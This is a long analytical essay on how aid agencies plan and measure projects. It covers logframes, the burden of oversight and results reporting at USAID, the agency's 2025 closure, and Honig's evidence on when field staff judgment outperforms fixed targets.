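Bakewell and Garbutt asked people directly whether they revised their logframes. Sida, the Swedish aid agency, had commissioned their 2005 review to help it write new reporting guidelines for charities, and allowed at most 120 hours for the work. They planned about ten telephone interviews, then added a questionnaire to reach more people. The organisations that replied included donors, consultancies, and charities in Europe and in developing countries. They heard from only one or two people in each organisation, and promised them anonymity.

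The sample could be biased in either direction. All the interviews were with headquarters staff, and the replies suggested that managers with many projects liked the logframe more than people closer to the work did, so the review may understate the discontent. But the questionnaire was titled "The use and abuse of the logical framework approach", which might have attracted people with a complaint.

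Organisations could in theory revise a logframe during a project, at least at the level of outputs, but they rarely did. One donor's representative claimed to encourage partners to review their logframes but also thought a well-designed one wouldn't need changing. A charity that heard both views would probably hesitate to ask for a change, since asking would suggest it had designed the project badly.

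A local organisation in Central America had a logframe stating that it would construct a building to expand a business with a social purpose. The business turned out to be losing money, but the organisation still felt it had to build. Eventually it begged the charity that supported it for permission to postpone the work, and the charity was relieved that it had asked. Nobody seems to have refused a change before then, so the organisation's belief about what the logframe required was enough to keep a bad investment in the plan.

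Wide consultation could make a plan even harder to change. One charity spent two years preparing the logframe for a water project. Others had spent so many hours negotiating a logframe that they could hardly contemplate reopening it. Their reluctance is partly about fairness, because people may have made concessions to reach agreement, and changing one line can undo the bargain. ZOPP's designers had hoped that people would feel committed, but people could become committed to the plan itself and remain so after the reasons for it no longer held.

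Respondents also described benefits. One donor said the logframe reduced waffle in proposals. A charity that got less than half of its money from donors used it for all its own projects. Staff at another charity disliked the matrix but were signing up for training because they liked the way of thinking. Readers quoted in Devex's *Sounding off on logframes* were also positive, and one who had worked with logframes since 1994 valued them for planning, reporting and keeping everyone "on the same page". Most of these benefits come from writing or summarising the plan, so a logframe can provide them even if nobody revises it afterwards.

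There is little later evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how often projects revise their logframes, or compared projects that revised them with similar ones that didn't. Martinez and Cooper found that charities adapted parts of the funders' system for their own purposes, such as working more efficiently. They didn't establish how funders used the information, or whether the extra forms made reporting more consistent.

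### Is the tool at fault?

Solem documented a great deal of misuse but still blamed the users. MacArthur defended the matrix on similar grounds in 1994, arguing that critics wanted it to have qualities nobody had intended. They have a point about the lock-frame, since users were expected to revise the logframe under the 1979 manual, and nothing in its four columns prevents them from changing a number. A former British aid official, writing on Oxfam's blog, remembers a three-day logframe course meant to help staff think rigorously about how change happens. Other planning documents would also become fixed if a funder wrote them into a contract.

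Gasper asks whether we should judge a planning tool by its best, normal or worst use, and what skill and motivation we may assume in the average user. He objects to a defence that credits the logframe with every success and blames its users for every failure, since no evidence could then count against the tool. He also declines to call the logframe basically bad. On his approach, the fair test is how it performs under agencies' normal working conditions, which include hurried staff, ordinary skills and a funder with most of the power. Under those conditions, plans often stayed fixed even at USAID, which had the most experience, and at GTZ, which had the most elaborate procedure.

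Sida's record makes it harder to blame the recipients. When Sida adopted the logframe in the 1990s, it rushed to use it in projects before mastering it, and didn't use it for internal work. A follow-up study in Zambia and Zimbabwe found that this had seriously disrupted cooperation in some cases. One person asked whether it was right to demand that others do something Sida couldn't do itself.

The format also contributes to the problem, because an exact figure in every row gives a cautious official something to enforce, which a general description of the project would not. Gasper sees substantial truth in blaming both the unequal relationships in which agencies use the logframe and the ideas about management built into it. The remedy depends on which matters more in a given case. Training can help a manager who doesn't know she may revise the plan, but not one who knows this and expects to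 lose the next grant if she revises it.

Fixed outputs also suit some projects. A funder paying for a row of houses can reasonably specify the houses and expect to get them, because the builder knows how to produce them and little about the job should change. Gasper contrasts this with a project to strengthen communities, where nobody can specify the steps in advance as confidently.

### What the rules allow

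Donors officially favour revision, but they usually require a procedure for it. A USAID technical note claimed that preparing a logframe supports "adaptation and flexibility". The European Commission, however, makes the logframe part of its grant contracts, so a grant holder can't replace it without the Commission's agreement. This is a sensible safeguard against managers who would move a target to hide a failure, but it also makes honest managers argue for every important change.

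When donors loosen their rules, local partners don't always benefit. Bakewell and Garbutt found that charities were reluctant to use the freedom some donors gave them, and even more reluctant to pass it on. One Swedish charity admitted that Sida's requirements were quite relaxed, but still insisted on logframes from its partners because it saw no other way to manage its grants.

Bakewell and Garbutt proposed that the parties agree only on the overall goal and the first activities, then review the results and decide what to do next. The recipient would still account for all the money and explain each change of direction. Donors would penalise only organisations that carried on with something that didn't work. In the nurse project, the budget, honest accounts and the publication of births and deaths could remain firm commitments, while the target of 400 nurses became a first estimate. The manager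 could keep the old target on file beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, so that an evaluator could check whether the nurses had left before the manager changed the target.

A manager who isn't responsible for the outcome, and who may change the outputs, could end up responsible for nothing, which was USAID's complaint in 1969. Requiring her to show which assumption failed solves part of this problem, but someone at the funder then has to know the district well enough to judge her evidence. Bakewell and Garbutt weren't sure that donors could accept this arrangement. Aid budgets were growing, officials were under pressure to justify them to oversight bodies, and contracts were getting tighter.

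## The counter-bureaucracy and the politics of evidence in aid

Aid officials who hold charities to their logframes have overseers of their own. Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID from 2001 until early 2006, calls these overseers the "counter-bureaucracy" in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010). He borrows the term from the Georgetown professor William Gormley, who uses it for agencies whose main job is to monitor and criticise other agencies. During Natsios's tenure, USAID answered to its own inspector general, the White House budget office, Congress's auditors and several congressional committees, and had to follow 1,977 pages of federal purchasing rules.

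He argues that oversight bodies demand quick, countable results, so USAID's staff spend their time counting and choose programmes that produce good numbers. In his view, the programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country, so this oversight pushes aid away from the work that matters most.

### The demand for numbers

Natsios traces the demand to Robert McNamara, who brought management methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon in the 1960s and tried to judge the Vietnam War by kill ratios. In 1993 the Government Performance and Results Act required every federal agency to set goals and report whether it was meeting them. USAID applied the law more zealously than most agencies. The State Department was trying to absorb USAID at the time, and USAID's head, Brian Atwood, hoped that measured results would prove to its enemies that aid worked. A former senior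 budget official said USAID took "a double or triple dose" and used numerical indicators where they made no sense.

Atwood came to agree that the agency had gone too far. He said some programmes needed five or ten years to achieve anything, but the inspector general wanted goals and measurements every six months and used them to shut down programmes that weren't working in the short term.

In 2006 the State Department set up an office to direct foreign aid, which drew up 400 standard indicators, and by 2010 there were 1,100. Natsios calls the belief that counting everything will lead to better policy and management "obsessive measurement disorder". Aid workers took up the phrase. Oxfam's *Are we suffering from obsessive measurement disorder* lists symptoms such as an evaluation with more than 25 "key" questions, and its author admits to having once proposed that they start measuring learning.

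Natsios thought one of the most destructive measures was the "burn rate", the speed at which a programme spent its money. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, White House officials asked for it at a monthly meeting. An aid officer who consulted Afghans about a project could expect long negotiations, which slowed spending. The measure therefore rewarded officers for leaving Afghans out and paying large contractors instead.

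### What staff did in response

Ken Schofield, a former USAID mission director in the Philippines, told Natsios that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year. He estimated that the agency had hired at least a third of its officers for compliance work. USAID faced stiff penalties for breaking its overseers' rules, but none if its staff never discussed reform with local officials and businesspeople.

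Spending also moved towards health programmes, which rose from about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for governance and the rule of law got 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID's scholarships for people from poorer countries, which numbered 17,000 to 18,000 in the 1980s, had fallen to fewer than 1,000 a year. Agency staff considered them its most successful type of programme, but the scholarships couldn't produce the outcome figures that overseers wanted in the time allowed.

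These figures are consistent with Natsios's argument but don't prove it. He himself says health spending also grew because nobody lobbies against fighting disease, whereas environmental groups and American farmers oppose some agricultural aid. There was also an AIDS epidemic, and in 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion to fight it. The evidence about staff time is more direct, because filling in forms leaves officers less time to visit clinics. But it comes from the experience of Natsios and his colleagues, and he found no research on how compliance affected American aid.

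The AIDS money went to PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Its first director, Randall Tobias, had run the drug company Eli Lilly, and he designed a programme that was much the same in every country and produced a huge amount of data. Staff counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs. Many never came back, so the total overstated how many people were in treatment. Field staff complained to Natsios that they spent virtually all their time on forms and reports. For the first five years, little of the money went to building local health institutions, except in South Africa, where the government wouldn't let the Americans pay for the drugs.

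Officials in Washington admired the results. When Bush announced a malaria programme in 2005, Natsios agreed to run it the same way, in a memo he describes as capitulating to the counter-bureaucracy. Malaria fell substantially in the countries the programme covered, but he doubted the gains would outlast the funding.

### Are measurable programmes the least transformational?

The smallpox campaign is an obvious counterexample. Health workers could count the cases, which fell to zero, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Few aid programmes of any kind have changed as much. HIV treatment is another counterexample. By 2010, about 2.5 million people were reportedly taking antiretroviral drugs through PEPFAR, and many would have died without them.

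Natsios accepts that PEPFAR saved lives, but he calls it disaster relief in disguise, because patients need the drugs for the rest of their lives and the programme would collapse if the American money stopped. He takes development to mean building institutions that a country can run by itself after the aid ends. His worry about PEPFAR is serious, but his view of development makes his claim about measurement true largely by definition. If only lasting institutions count as transformation, and nobody can tell whether they last until the money has gone, then nothing an agency measures during a programme can show that it was transformational.

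His own evidence suggests that people can measure institution-building if they wait. USAID commissioned researchers at Vanderbilt University and the University of Pittsburgh to compare 20 years of its spending on democracy programmes with standard ratings of how democratic countries were. They found a significant positive effect, which often appeared several years later. In Afghanistan, USAID and other donors built a chain of basic health clinics after 2001, and by 2008 deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%. Other changes in those years may explain part of the fall. Still, USAID's health staff had predicted that measurable results would take at least six or seven years, and annual reports would have missed them.

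Institution-building also fails, sometimes without the people in charge noticing. USAID had built services in Asia that sent advisers to farmers to keep Green Revolution farming methods in use. When the agency's evaluators asked hundreds of farmers whether the advisers were useful, most said no, and USAID phased the programme out. In *USAID*, a review of Natsios's essay, Rogers (2010) adds that many people doubt that aid can transform a country at all. She quotes the economist William Easterly, who wanted aid to pay for particular tasks that people clearly want done.

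This disagreement depends on how likely projects like rebuilding the nursing school are to work, as some invented figures show. Suppose the funder can spend its $2 million on either foreign nurses or the school. The nurses would attend 4,000 extra births a year for four years, or 16,000 in total. Rebuilding the school would add nothing in the first four years but, if it worked, would add 2,000 attended births a year for the next twenty, or 40,000 in total. The school is therefore the better choice on average if its chance of working is above 40% (16,000 ÷ 40,000). Natsios writes as though the chance were usually high, while Easterly thinks it is low. The year 4 survey can't settle this, because it would show no extra births from the school whether or not the school later worked.

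A weaker claim still holds. An agency whose overseers judge it each year by what it can count will favour work whose results come quickly and are under its control, whether or not that work does the most good. Sometimes this leads it to the right programme, as it would have with smallpox vaccination. But it may pass over a better programme whose results come late or depend on other people.

### Natsios's remedies

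Most of Natsios's proposals need only the weaker claim. He would divide aid into service delivery, institution-building and policy reform, and evaluate each differently. He would exempt scholarships, research centres and conflict prevention from short-term indicators. Overseers would rarely judge a programme by how fast it spent money, and would judge aid given for diplomatic or military reasons by whether it served those purposes. Evaluators would interview the people a programme was supposed to help, in several countries, as USAID's evaluation centre had done with the Asian farmers before Tobias abolished the centre. Natsios accepts that politicians also need simple figures to defend aid to voters, but he would keep those separate from the detailed studies that professionals use.

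Natsios would also leave decisions to the officers closest to the work. The officer who designed a project would stay in the country to run it, and an evaluation at the end would affect her pay and promotion. He had little evidence on whether officers with more freedom got better results, though researchers have since collected some. If institutions take years to show results, an evaluation at the end of one officer's posting would also come too early for the programmes he most wants to protect.

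### Who decides what counts as evidence

USAID's quarrel with the Pentagon over Afghan schools shows why people fight over indicators. The Pentagon wanted to judge the education programme by the number of school buildings. USAID wanted to count the children in school, the proportion who were girls, the textbooks, and the trained teachers who were being paid and turning up. Neither side's indicators would have measured whether the children were learning, but the choice of indicators affected which side looked competent. The military built schools quickly, but the education ministry never staffed many of them. USAID was slower because it consulted villages and got the ministry to agree on each site.

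A network of aid workers and academics turned disputes like this into a general argument. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *The Big Push Forward*, the network began in September 2010 as "the Big Pushback" against a narrowing of what people in aid value and how they measure it. One experience behind it was having to make up a number for a donor's new logframe. Many of the donor's own staff knew this requirement distorted such programmes but seemed powerless to change it.

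*The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, by two of the network's organisers (Eyben and Roche, 2013), argued that "evidence" in aid had come to mean proof of "what works", preferably from a rigorous experiment, rather than whatever people observe or experience. That definition suits a vaccine better than, say, a campaign to get women a vote on the village council, where what works depends on who opposes the campaign and how they react.

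*The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development* (2015), which the same authors edited with Irene Guijt and Cathy Shutt, asks who decides which evidence is credible, and whether the drive to measure results can adequately capture change that challenges unequal power. If the donor sets the questions, villagers' knowledge of why women avoid a clinic may not count until a consultant has put it into a survey. *Uncovering the Politics of 'Evidence' and 'Results'* (2013), the background paper for a conference that led to the book, looks for the vested interests behind phrases such as "hard evidence" and "value for money".

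This argument is a good reason to ask what is missing from a set of results, but not to reject them. If Congress pays for malaria surveys because it likes health programmes, the infection rates may still be accurate. Power has more influence over which rates people collect and which questions they never ask than over the accuracy of the results.

The book's subtitle, *Playing the Game to Change the Rules?*, suggests that staff can also turn results tools to their own use. Atwood tried to protect USAID with performance data, and British social planners used the logframe's assumptions column to make engineers think about people. Natsios once asked a senior officer why so many lawyers had become heads of USAID missions. The officer replied that lawyers knew best how far they could put good development practice ahead of the management rules without getting into legal trouble. Alexius and Vähämäki,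 in a book that takes its central question from Natsios's "disorder", also report that measurement requirements hinder aid work in some cases and support it in others. Removing a requirement could therefore take away a tool that a resourceful official was using.

Natsios and the network agree about the damage but not entirely about who should make the decisions. Natsios would move authority from auditors to USAID's technical experts, but to a villager these experts are also powerful outsiders with their own ideas of what counts. As a former head of the agency, he also had an obvious interest in lighter supervision.

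### What donors owe taxpayers and recipients

In a review of the 2015 book, Green, an Oxfam adviser, raises the common-sense objection by asking who could be against achieving results and knowing whether you have. Taxpayers have to pay for aid whether they want to or not, and they seldom see what it buys. Recipients arguably have a stronger claim to be told what aid achieved, because they live with a bad project and can't vote out the government that paid for it.

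Natsios grants much of this. He thinks inspectors general should keep auditing the money, investigating theft and reporting on weak management, and objects mainly when auditors judge whether a programme works. USAID did need investigators. Devex's *USAID inspector general warned of oversight failures before aid shutdown* reports that between October 2019 and June 2024 the World Food Programme told USAID about 519 instances of potential misconduct but told the inspector general about only 29. Delays in reporting held up investigators who needed to preserve evidence and interview witnesses.

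Good measurement can improve a programme as well as police it. Hulme and Yanguas (2014), in *The role and politics of evidence in development*, credit the success of Progresa, Mexico's cash payment scheme for poor families, to the data its staff produced at every stage, which were used to run the programme. They also discuss a report by Britain's aid watchdog, which found that pressure to show results had led the aid ministry to use evidence selectively.

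USAID had begun to do more of the first kind of work. Custer, Burgess and colleagues (2026) say in *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned* that the agency's evaluations emphasised compliance over learning for most of its history. In 2011 a new policy required staff to plan evaluations when they designed a programme and to publish the findings. In 2022 USAID hired the economist Dean Karlan to lead a new office of more than 30 people. He told NPR (2025) that he had come to help choose effective programmes and get "more bang for our buck". By the time he left, about $1.7 billion had moved towards evidence-backed approaches, according to Ideas in Development's *Moving billions towards evidence*. His office's work suggests that the demand for accountability is a good reason to test whether aid works, but a much weaker reason to have 1,100 indicators.

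### Did results reporting protect USAID?

Atwood's bet on performance data had already given mixed results in the 1990s. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center graded the performance reports of 24 federal departments and agencies, and USAID came first. Critics still said the agency couldn't demonstrate results. USAID escaped the merger with the State Department, but Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, with saving it.

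In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID. At a U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that February, Max Primorac of the Heritage Foundation, a former USAID official, accused the agency of spending money instead of achieving concrete outcomes. He also cited an audit that said USAID couldn't account for the overhead charges on $142 billion of awards. But much of his case concerned values, including gender, population control and climate policy. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, likewise called the agency's programmes "indefensible" (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at HFAC Hearing on the USAID Betrayal*, 2025). Natsios told the hearing that seven levels of oversight covered every line of USAID's work, and that calling its oversight irresponsible was "utter nonsense".

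The overseers' work won the agency little credit. In March 2025 Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting team, said that "there are no controls" over charities that receive government grants. Igoe (2025), in *The race to salvage USAID's institutional memory*, notes that Musk offered no evidence for his claim that many of these charities were essentially scams, and that experts widely thought American aid involved too much compliance work, at the expense of effectiveness. In a 2025 poll cited by Custer and colleagues, Americans also overestimated spending on foreign aid, guessing on average that it took 26% of the federal budget when the true share was under 1%.

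Measured results may have done more for individual programmes. Mast told the February hearing that PEPFAR had its funding back because it had proved lifesaving. In September 2025 the State Department's global health bureau held nearly two-thirds of the $51.5 billion in commitments transferred from USAID, though officials had already paid out most of that sum. Health was a large part of the portfolio before the closure, and PEPFAR had admirers in both parties, so these facts don't show that measured results saved any programme.

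There is also evidence that the people making the cuts weren't interested in cost-effectiveness. Karlan offered to help identify the most cost-effective programmes and got no response, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Kellogg Prof. Dean Karlan resigns as chief economist* (2025). Statecraft, a policy podcast, had criticised Musk's team for cutting the most effective programmes. Brian Frantz, a former senior USAID officer whom the administration asked to justify his highest-priority programmes, later called its review a "sham" in a Devex article.

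Decades of results reporting therefore didn't save USAID. This is one case, and nobody knows whether the agency would have closed sooner without its reports. But many of its opponents objected to its goals, and that objection could not have been answered with performance reports.

### Oversight and evaluation after the closure

The State Department took over what remained of USAID's work in July 2025, while reorganising itself. In Ukraine alone it received 37 programmes, worth $2.7 billion. The department's inspector general counted 1,504 transferred awards in more than 100 countries (*Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs*, 2026). Officials in two bureaus estimated that their aid portfolios had grown about tenfold. Employees also described problems with staffing, training and access to computer systems. By July 2026 the department still hadn't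 fully carried out recommendations the inspector general made in May 2025.

Some field oversight weakened in Syria and Iraq, where the US government ended contracts with the outside firms that monitored its humanitarian programmes, according to USAID OIG's *Operation Inherent Resolve Lead Inspector General Quarterly Report to Congress*. But USAID's inspector general kept working after most of the agency was gone. In March 2026, it published a review of the agency's information security with five recommendations, including one to add cybersecurity duties to staff job descriptions (USAID OIG, 2026).

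The record of what the programmes had achieved nearly disappeared in February 2025, when USAID's website went offline along with its public library of evaluations. Publish What You Fund's *Why US foreign assistance data must stay public* (2025) found that links to USAID's documents in the main international aid database no longer worked. The Institute for Development Impact, a Washington organisation that had been building an AI tool from the library, had finished copying about 110,000 documents a week before Trump took office. AidData, a research group at William & Mary university in Virginia, now hosts about 4,500 evaluations from 2000 to 2023. A high-school student had downloaded more than 4,000 for a machine-learning project and asked AidData to keep them when the library went offline.

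## When field judgment does better than measured targets

Dan Honig, a political scientist who has worked on aid in East Timor and Liberia, has tested whether projects go better when field officers have the freedom Natsios wanted for them. He studies "navigation by judgment", his term for field staff steering a project by what they know of the place instead of following head office or targets set in advance. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) describes this as a second-best strategy. Field staff make mistakes, and an agency should rely on their judgment only where tight control would do more harm.

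### What staff stop finding out

Head offices have good reasons to control field staff. An officer far from supervision can steal, favour her friends or pursue her own plans, and an honest officer can be wrong. Control also gets people in different places to do the same thing, which helps when one procedure works everywhere, as it does with most vaccines.

Honig takes the case against control from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 described a trade-off between a superior's control and a subordinate's initiative. People in the field can learn things that their superiors can't, but they have little reason to make the effort if they can't act on what they learn.

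Suppose an officer on the nurse project could spend a day a week in the villages finding out why women stay at home to give birth. She has a 30% chance of finding a change that would add 1,000 attended births a year. If she can make the change herself, the visits add an average of 300 births a year (0.3 × 1,000). If head office approves only one such change in ten, they add an average of 30. She could spend the same day keeping the clinics supplied, which would reliably add 100. A conscientious officer would therefore make the visits in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, head office would lose even the changes it would have approved.

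Much of what a field officer might learn is "soft information", which only the person who gathered it can directly verify. She may be fairly sure that a senior nurse is scaring off poorer women, without having anything to put in a report. Honig imagines an officer running a youth training scheme with a government minister who is about to fall out with the prime minister. The next minister will probably neglect anything her predecessor was known for. An officer who sees this coming can bring more career civil servants onto the steering committee and consult the minister less, but she could hardly prove to head office that she was right.

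Field judgment is more useful in unpredictable settings, where a plan soon goes out of date and an officer may have to change it quickly. It is also more useful when outsiders would find the result hard to verify. An inspector can check whether a road exists and measure its length, but a justice system is harder to check. The number of courthouses or trained judges is weak evidence of whether people get fair trials, and staff who have to raise that number may neglect the trials.

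Judgment can be the better choice without being especially good, as some more invented figures show. Suppose the nurse project's fixed plan adds 4,000 attended births if the district stays as the planners expected, and 1,000 if it doesn't. An officer who is free to change the plan adds 4,000 when she chooses well, which is 70% of the time, and 1,000 when she doesn't, for an average of 3,100 (0.7 × 4,000 + 0.3 × 1,000). In a district with a 90% chance of staying as expected, the fixed plan does better, averaging 3,700. In a district with a 40% chance, it averages only 2,200, because the plan is wrong 60% of the time and the officer is still wrong only 30% of the time. A real officer would probably make more mistakes in the second district too, so she overtakes the plan only if her judgment gets worse more slowly than the plan does.

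### Nine agencies and 9,312 projects

To test the idea about unpredictability, Honig assembled ratings of 9,312 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Staff or evaluators had rated each project's overall success, and he converted their ratings to a six-point scale. He measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which scores every country each year on its security, government, economy and social development. More fragile countries score higher; in 2014 Armenia scored 7 and Nigeria 17.

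No agency publishes a measure of how much freedom its field staff have, so Honig built one from surveys that followed the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement between donors and recipient countries on making aid work better. Two of the measure's five components reflect pressure from politicians at home: whether the donor makes recipients buy from its own country's firms, and whether it pays out what it said it would. The other three reflect how willing the donor is to use the recipient government's own financial systems, purchasing systems and staff. The five are averaged into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more autonomy.

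These components describe how a donor treats governments. Honig assumes that an agency that does not trust a finance ministry will not trust its own officers either. As a check, he asked 28 aid experts to what extent each agency's field offices could make important decisions, and their answers correlated fairly well with his score (0.73).

One agency's 4 may be another's 5, so he compared each agency's ratings only with its other ratings. His main equation gives the change in a project's rating for each extra point of fragility:

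change in rating = −0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy score

The European Commission has the lowest autonomy score of the nine agencies, 0.56. The equation predicts a fall of about 0.055 for the Commission with each point of fragility, or just over half a point across the ten-point gap between a country like Armenia and one like Nigeria. DFID, Britain's aid ministry at the time, has the highest score, 0.80, and its predicted fall across the same gap is only about 0.06. All the agencies do worse in fragile countries, but the equation predicts smaller falls for the more autonomous ones.

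Honig's book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) refers to more than 14,000 projects. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig, 2020) says that this is the size of his full database, which covers 40 years and 180 countries. The article's analysis needs a fragility score for each project, and the fragility index begins only in 1994, which probably explains most of the difference.

The larger study also bears on the second condition. Honig found that the advantage of autonomy came mainly from sectors where results are hard to verify. For example, it appeared in managing farm water supplies but not in building irrigation systems, and in running a transport system but not in building roads.

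### How far the ratings can be trusted

Agencies had an interest in rating their own projects well, and the average rating was a generous 4.3 out of 6. Honig compared each agency only with itself, so a bias that raised all of one agency's ratings equally would not affect the result, but a bias that was larger in more fragile countries could. For example, if DFID's staff were freer than the Commission's to excuse a poor project in a dangerous country, DFID's ratings would not fall there even if its projects did worse.

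Honig checked for this by accounting for who did the rating (project staff, an agency's evaluation office or outside contractors), and the pattern remained. He also read the archived papers for about a dozen World Bank projects and rated them himself before looking at the official scores. His ratings were all within one point of the Bank's. That is reassuring about the Bank's ratings, but no other agency opened its archives in the same way.

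Another possibility is that the autonomous agencies were better at choosing where to work. Honig counted each agency's projects by country, sector and year and found no sign that the agencies chose differently as fragility rose. But when he compared projects in the same country and narrow sector, the gap between the Commission and DFID shrank from about half a point to a quarter of a point, and the statistical evidence for it weakened.

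The small number of agencies is a more serious problem. Honig's appendix also estimates the effect of fragility for each agency using only that agency's projects. The last column below shows how many standard deviations the agency's ratings fall when fragility rises by ten points. A standard deviation is the typical spread of an agency's ratings, roughly one point on the six-point scale.

| Agency | Projects | Autonomy score | Fall in rating (standard deviations) |
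|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 538 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| GIZ (GTZ's successor) | 108 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| KfW (German development bank) | 1,052 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| JICA (Japan's aid agency) | 672 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IFAD (UN fund for farming) | 31 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
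| DFID | 1,795 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

DFID is an outlier in both of the last two columns. Among the other eight agencies, autonomy has almost no relation to how far ratings fell. The Asian Development Bank has the third-highest autonomy score and the steepest fall. The Commission has the lowest score, but its ratings fell less than those of five other agencies, and by about half as much as the main equation predicts. This check is rough, because it gives IFAD's 31 projects the same weight as the World Bank's 3,531 and ignores differences that Honig's full analysis allows for. But it suggests that his result depends heavily on DFID, which may have coped well because it trusted its field staff or because of some other feature of the agency.

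Honig points out that his sample includes none of the ten least autonomous agencies, such as USAID, which ranks 30th of the 33 donors he scored. Each agency has a single autonomy score for all twenty years, although governments and budgets changed. Because he compares each agency only with itself, his results can show that DFID's ratings fell less than the World Bank's between easier and harder countries, but not that DFID's projects in Nigeria were better.

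The index measures poverty and bad government as well as instability, and a country can be poor and badly governed in much the same way for decades. Some of the effect Honig attributes to unpredictability may therefore come from working with a weak state.

### Counting trainees in South Africa

To compare agencies directly, Honig studied four pairs of projects, each with one from USAID and one from DFID. Two pairs were in South Africa and two in Liberia, and he drew on interviews with more than 135 people. One pair aimed to help South African municipalities plan, send out bills and manage their debts. The two projects were almost the same size, and USAID's ran from 2004 to 2010 and DFID's from 2003 to 2009.

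USAID sent trainers to hold sessions of a day or two, often in a conference room, and counted attendance. One person involved called this counting "bums on seats". The attendance figures were accurate, but the people running the project told Honig that the training had little effect. One trainer explained that he had no authority over the officials he was training, who sometimes told him they had other priorities.

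DFID paid advisers to live in the municipalities for two or three years. Each adviser assessed the local problems, wrote a work plan and reported on how well it was going. Honig compares this to letting students write, sit and mark their own exam. DFID had very little control, and only some advisers changed how their municipality worked. Honig still judged DFID's project clearly more successful than USAID's. When he visited the municipalities, everyone remembered their DFID adviser, but he repeatedly had to remind people that USAID's project had existed.

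From headquarters, USAID's project could easily have looked more successful than DFID's. Honig requested the records of both. USAID's included attendance lists, training materials and expense reports, which would have shown an official in Washington that the project had delivered its outputs, but not whether anyone had learned anything. DFID's contained the advisers' own accounts, which described successes but also failures that an official in London would have had to explain.

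The two cases differ in more than their use of judgment. An adviser who lives in a town for two years might do more good than a visiting trainer even if head office set all his targets. USAID did eventually place some advisers in municipalities and had them report the number of meetings held and guidelines drafted, but only after years of training programs, so this isn't a fair test of resident advisers working to targets. There is better evidence that measurement affected the original choice of method. *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig 2014), an early paper from the same research, reports that USAID had considered using resident advisers and decided against it, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently.

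He gives another example from Liberia, where the health ministry had not produced a financial statement in over a decade. In 2006 the minister asked USAID to help set up a finance office. USAID declined, but DFID agreed. DFID's staff in the country saw that the new office was failing before there were any figures to judge it by. They concluded that the wrong people were running it and had them replaced. By 2014 the office had a good reputation. With a quarterly target, DFID would probably have found the problem later, if at all.

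Aid workers often tell stories like these, but Honig concedes that they may be a biased sample. People are more likely to remember and talk about a rule that stopped them doing something useful than one that prevented a mistake.

### Where targets worked

Measured targets did better in one of the four pairs, in which USAID and DFID were both trying to stop South African mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review on an Australian aid policy blog, reports that USAID's approach of measuring outputs was highly successful, while DFID's more open-ended project failed because it didn't concentrate on delivering one simple thing. Antiretroviral drugs prevent most of these infections, so the number of mothers who take them is a good guide to the number of babies protected. Iodine programmes suit a four-row logframe for the same reason.

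This pair had the easiest result to verify and the more stable country. Judgment did better in the other three, including the municipal pair, where the country was fairly predictable but the result was hard to measure. This evidence suggests that targets are the better choice only when a project has both a stable setting and a verifiable result. Four pairs are too few to establish that, especially since the same two agencies appear in all of them.

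Even a countable output can mislead if nobody checks what it leads to. *Choices, choices*, a post from the International Growth Centre (IGC), a British-funded research organisation, retells a case from Honig's book. A project in East Timor trained people to advise farmers and counted how many it had trained. The trainees kept leaving for better jobs, so the farmers gained nothing, but the figures looked good and the project carried on. The nurse project would have the same problem if it counted its 400 exam passes. It could instead count the nurses still working in the district a year later, which would be nearly as easy and much closer to the aim. In a case like this, a better indicator may do more good than giving staff more freedom.

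### Evidence from civil services

Research outside foreign aid avoids some of the weaknesses in Honig's data. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied 4,700 projects run by 63 organisations in Nigeria's civil service and surveyed how those organisations were managed. Independent engineers, rather than the organisations themselves, assessed how much of each project was complete. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. In an earlier working paper version, a one standard deviation increase in autonomy was associated with 18% higher completion.

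Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in Ghana. They combined progress reports on 3,600 projects with a similar survey of ministries and departments. The two studies share two authors and a method, so they are not independent of each other, but both are independent of Honig.

These studies support Honig's general view that control can do harm, but they fit less well with his conditions for when autonomy helps. IGC's *managing bureaucrats* explains that the Nigerian projects were mostly construction, such as roads and buildings. An outsider can easily verify whether a road is finished, so by Honig's account monitoring should work quite well there. Perhaps autonomy helps in a wider range of projects than he thinks. Or perhaps well-run organisations both finish their roads and trust their staff, in which case giving more autonomy to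 a badly run one might not help. Both studies report correlations, so neither can rule out the second explanation.

A study of private firms is closer to Honig's point about unpredictability. Aghion and several colleagues examined companies in eleven rich countries during the recession that began in 2008. In the industries hit hardest, firms that left more decisions to local plant managers did better than centralised ones. But a firm's head office can let a manager decide how to run a plant and still judge her by the profits, while an aid agency has no such figure for a project to improve a town's government.

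### Freedom on paper

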